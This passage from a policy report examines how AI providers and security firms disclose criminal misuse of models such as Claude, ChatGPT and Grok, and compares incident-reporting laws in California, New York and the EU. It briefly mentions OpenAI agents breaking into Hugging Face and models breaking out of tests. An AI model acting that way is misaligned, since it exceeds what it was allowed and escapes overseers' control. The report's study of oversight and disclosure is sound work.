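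OpenAI has been reporting misuse since February 2024. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, or about two a month. Its main reports have since come out roughly every four months, but in 2026 they were mostly about scams and political manipulation. February's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists two scam operations, four covert influence operations and one case of what OpenAI calls "virtual targeting". The June report and October's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered only influence operations.

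OpenAI also publishes some cases separately. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* appeared on 30 September 2026, about 12 weeks after the earliest activity it describes. Anthropic reported GTG-1002 a little faster, in two months, but the two periods aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic's starts when it noticed the attack.

Microsoft can see parts of an attack that Anthropic can't easily see, because it makes the email services and operating systems that many victims use. Its July 2026 report on the hotel thefts, which Anthropic later linked to GTG-20006, described how the attackers stole data and delivered malicious software. Two months later, Anthropic reported what the group had used Claude for, which Microsoft could not easily have found out.

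What xAI and DeepSeek could report also depends on what passes through their servers. CyberCartel used copies of xAI's Grok to analyse the data from its attacks, so xAI's records might show what the group obtained. Straiker did not check this for each target. DeepSeek can report on people who use its hosted service, but not on those who run its open-weight models themselves.

### Sharing between companies

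OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so the evidence that one provider lacks may be in a competitor's records.

One of OpenAI's cases from October 2025 shows how companies can combine evidence. OpenAI had banned a set of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. In at least one instance, the email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Connecting the account to the phishing required both OpenAI's account records and the sender address that recipients could see.

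OpenAI's records also support Volexity's suspicion that one of these groups was using language models.

After a separate scam case, OpenAI banned the accounts and gave indicators to industry partners and authorities. Private sharing like this can be quick because the companies don't need to write for the public or agree on who was responsible. But it raises privacy questions, because an email address or payment record may belong to an innocent person whose account the attacker stole. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing only details they have tied to an attack, and by treating a match as a reason to investigate rather than ban someone.

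The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a regular way to share some of this information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum can't cover every case unless the companies involved are members. CyberCartel used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, and only Anthropic was among the founders.

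Government agencies can fill some of the gaps. A national agency such as Britain's NCSC can receive reports from companies that compete with one another, and a hospital may take the agency's call more seriously than an email from an AI company it has never dealt with. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 mentions only "relevant authorities", so the public can't tell whether the agencies of every affected country received a warning.

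### Cases that outsiders published first

Security companies and independent researchers, rather than the providers, made several of the best-known cases of 2026 public. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) describes how Gambit recovered material from an attacker's servers and found that this one operator had broken into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The story came out on 25 February, less than two weeks after the campaign ended.

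OpenAI published its February threat report on the same day, but none of the case studies listed in its contents is about the Mexican intrusions. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) quotes a statement OpenAI gave to journalists, in which the company said that it had identified the hacker's attempts and that its tools had refused to comply, and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. It is unclear from the statement whether OpenAI had noticed the attempts before Gambit contacted it.

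The press coverage also left some doubt about which model did what. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said that "it" had produced thousands of detailed reports on which systems the operator should attack next. Security Boulevard took "it" to mean ChatGPT, but Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* printed the same words in an article mainly about Claude. OpenAI's statement fits Engadget's version better. Either provider could have settled this by publishing a short account of what its model did.

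An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. The spokesperson added that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest model at the time, included tools to disrupt such misuse. Months later, Opus 4.6 still had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests, so these tools presumably detected misuse without stopping it as it happened. A full report could have explained how the tools differed from blocking safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the same months but doesn't include the Mexican case among its cyber case studies.

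The pattern continued through the year. OALABS described the 14 breached companies in June. In August, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, had studied records that hackers accidentally left exposed, including prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Straiker, Acronis and SOCRadar followed in the autumn.

Even an attacker's own files don't settle everything. OALABS could not confirm that its attacker had made any money.

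Most of the models in the Talos records were closed, so their providers' servers had handled much of the same activity, and the providers may have noticed some of it. A provider may have banned the accounts months earlier and told nobody, so an outsider publishing first doesn't prove that the provider missed the attack.

### How much to publish

The same detail can help some people stop an attack and others copy it, but how much it helps each group varies a great deal. A victim can search its records for a network address, which is almost useless to an imitator. A description of how people and agents divided the work helps defenders plan but also gives an imitator an outline. Researchers would value the prompts and code that Easterly asked for, but a criminal could reuse them directly.

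A sensible provider would publish the addresses of the attackers' servers, describe the method in general terms and show the prompts only to researchers it has vetted. In November 2025 Anthropic published a general description but kept the addresses private. An official investigation may still have been watching the servers, for example, which would explain that choice better than fear of imitators does.

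Anthropic notes that attack software anyone can download reproduces much of GTG-1002's scaffold. That software was easier to copy than the November report, which was 13 pages long and contained no code, though the report may still have helped to spread GTG-1002's methods.

Publicity is harder to separate from disclosure. When a provider reports misuse, it admits that someone got past its safeguards, but it also tells customers that its model is powerful and its investigators are good. Outsiders who report misuse have similar interests. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before its Mexican findings appeared, and Straiker sells protection for AI agents.

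Providers could make their reports easier to judge by stating, for every case, when the attacker began, when the provider noticed and when it warned the victims. Logan Graham gave Congress some of this information about GTG-1002 when he testified that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks. When outsiders find a case, the provider could also state whether it already knew about it. These details might embarrass a slow provider, but an imitator would learn very little from them.

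## Which incidents must providers report by law?

Anthropic chose to publish its account of GTG-1002. If the same campaign happened in early 2027, European Union rules would probably require a report to regulators, but the laws of California and New York almost certainly wouldn't. The two states require reports only of extreme events, and no campaign made public so far clearly qualifies.

### Who must report, and to whom

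The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In March 2026, New York's governor signed a similar law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with almost the same definitions. A company that only builds products on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

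In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote, adds details such as deadlines. Providers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

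| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
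| Regular summary | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from 2028 | None required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority.

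Only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million can be fined under the state laws, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine if they don't. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

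The public will learn little from either state's reports. Both states exempt individual reports from their public-records laws. California's legislators argued for the exemption on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The yearly summaries for the governor and legislature combine the details, so a reader may not be able to match an entry to a known campaign.

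### Testing GTG-1002 against the definitions

Suppose a provider discovers a campaign like GTG-1002 in January 2027, when all these laws apply. The attackers have targeted about 30 organisations, broken into a handful of them and taken data. Nobody is known to have died.

| Where | What counts as an incident | Does the campaign qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No. The attackers used the model as customers and never had its weights |
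| California, New York | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| California, New York | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No. People deceived the model |
| California, New York | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | Almost certainly not |
| EU (the Act) | Death or serious harm to health | None known |
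| EU (the Act) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No. The known harm was theft |
| EU (the Act) | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Unclear |
| EU (the Act) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Unclear |
| EU (the Code) | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person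 did it.

The campaign probably didn't cause enough damage to exceed the $1 billion threshold. If the attackers entered five organisations, the average loss would have to exceed $200 million. Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets might count, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't. Neither law specifies whether copying data is a "loss" when the owner still has the original, or defines "single incident". If each break-in is a separate incident, one victim would have to lose more than $1 billion.

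The campaign also had human supervision, since GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in. It seems weak to argue that a few minutes of approval during hours of automated work isn't "meaningful" when the intrusion would have stopped without it. Oddly, the wording means that if two campaigns did equal damage, only the one without a human approver would count as this kind of risk.

California officials seem to read "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" narrowly, though the phrase could also cover a small harm from a danger that could have become catastrophic. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the incident.

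The EU's definitions are broader, but a provider still might not have to report the campaign. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. State-backed spies stealing data from several organisations would seem serious enough, and Anthropic has signed the Code, so it would have a strong reason to report. But the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the campaign caused none of the listed harms. The law firm Latham & Watkins also found that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

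The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads directly or indirectly to one of the listed harms. A provider could argue that a model following a criminal's instructions hasn't malfunctioned, but this defence looks weak because "incident" is a broad word. The theft of personal data might also bring the campaign under the fundamental rights category, since the EU protects personal data as a fundamental right, but this may depend on whose data the attackers took and who broke which obligation.

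If the attackers had stopped a hospital's computers and one patient had died as a result, the EU definition would cover the incident, but one death is far below the American threshold of more than 50. "Loss of control" might not apply either, because the model would have been doing what its user wanted. The 24-hour rule wouldn't change this, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

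### When the clock starts

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign. A provider would have to report halfway through a similar investigation under the Code's five-day limit. The Code allows for this with an initial report, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists what the reports must contain, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

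The state reports can be much shorter. Both California and New York ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. New York's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's runs from "discovering" the incident, which could mean the first alarm or the end of an investigation.

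### The victim's duty is separate

An organisation that loses data may have to report the breach whether or not the intruder used AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. US states have their own breach laws, and companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors.

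A victim can comply with all these rules without mentioning a language model, often because it doesn't know one was used. Its records may show a stolen password, an unusual login and a large transfer of files, but the attacker's conversation with the model took place on other machines. The attacker's speed or senseless mistakes can be signs that a model was used, but they don't identify which one.

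The provider, by contrast, may know exactly what the model did but not whether the stolen files contained personal data, so it can't file the victim's report on the victim's behalf. The two reports would be most useful together, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the developer to warn the victim. California may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York may pass one to other government bodies. The victim may therefore still depend on the provider choosing to warn it.

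Developers and the public can both report incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A security company that finds an attacker's files could use it. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

### Federal proposals

Congress hasn't imposed an equivalent duty, and the Trump administration has focused on limiting state rules. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IAPP, the administration planned to use lawsuits and broadband funding cuts against such laws. DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. The administration has also proposed a national policy framework that would override state laws regulating AI development.

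An executive order can't repeal a state law. A court would have to find the law invalid, or Congress would have to override it. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it. Unless Congress also created a federal reporting duty, overriding the state laws would remove the existing requirement.

California and New York can each let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't, so California officials could stop hearing about incidents that they now have a right to hear about. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants Congress to adopt his state's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

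### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later.

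These demands don't create a continuing duty to report, but they can cover records of incidents far too small to fall under the state laws. The request for marketing material suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what happened. It isn't clear whether the demands cover criminal campaigns like GTG-1002, because the investigation followed a series of incidents that included models breaking out of tests. The records may stay private unless the agency brings a case.

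### Should the threshold be lower?

California may soon revise its law. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting and a power to order dangerous models shut down in an emergency (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement gave no new threshold. Newsroom America reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

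The main argument for a lower threshold is that smaller incidents, which the present one leaves out, would be more useful as warnings than reports of disasters that have already happened. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A law that does not require providers to report an incident like GTG-1002 will produce little evidence about this kind of misuse. GovAI adds that the public learned of recent incidents through companies' own disclosures, independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

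Opponents can reply that officials would have too many minor cases to review. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied come to about 16 a week from one provider. If each report took an official a day to review, reports from that provider would occupy about three officials, and reports from ten similar providers would occupy about 32. A large state could afford this, but most of those accounts never moved through a victim's network, so officials would spend much of their time on cases with no known victim.

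A threshold based on confirmed entry into several unrelated organisations would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report described six cyber groups over nine months. Those were selected cases, but the total number of qualifying campaigns was probably still far below 832.

If providers must report only the incidents they know about, they have a reason not to look for them. The provider with the best monitoring would file the most reports and might appear to have the most dangerous model. The European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That reduces the legal risk of reporting but not the embarrassment. The Code also requires signatories to follow media reports, research and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.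 A signatory therefore can't ignore a campaign that a security company has already made public.

A government office that collects these reports would hold a list of breached organisations, and attackers would like to steal it. Lawmakers could limit this risk by asking for little detail at first and keeping victims' names out of the central file unless an official needs them.

Providers can't report incidents they can't see, whatever the reporting threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which a worm, powered by publicly available models running locally, changed its strategy as it spread. A victim or researcher would have to be the first to report an attack like that.

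New York can add reporting requirements more easily than California. Its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, although it would probably need the legislature to change the definition of an incident. California's emergency office has no such general power. SB 53 requires another state department to recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not to the list of reportable incidents.
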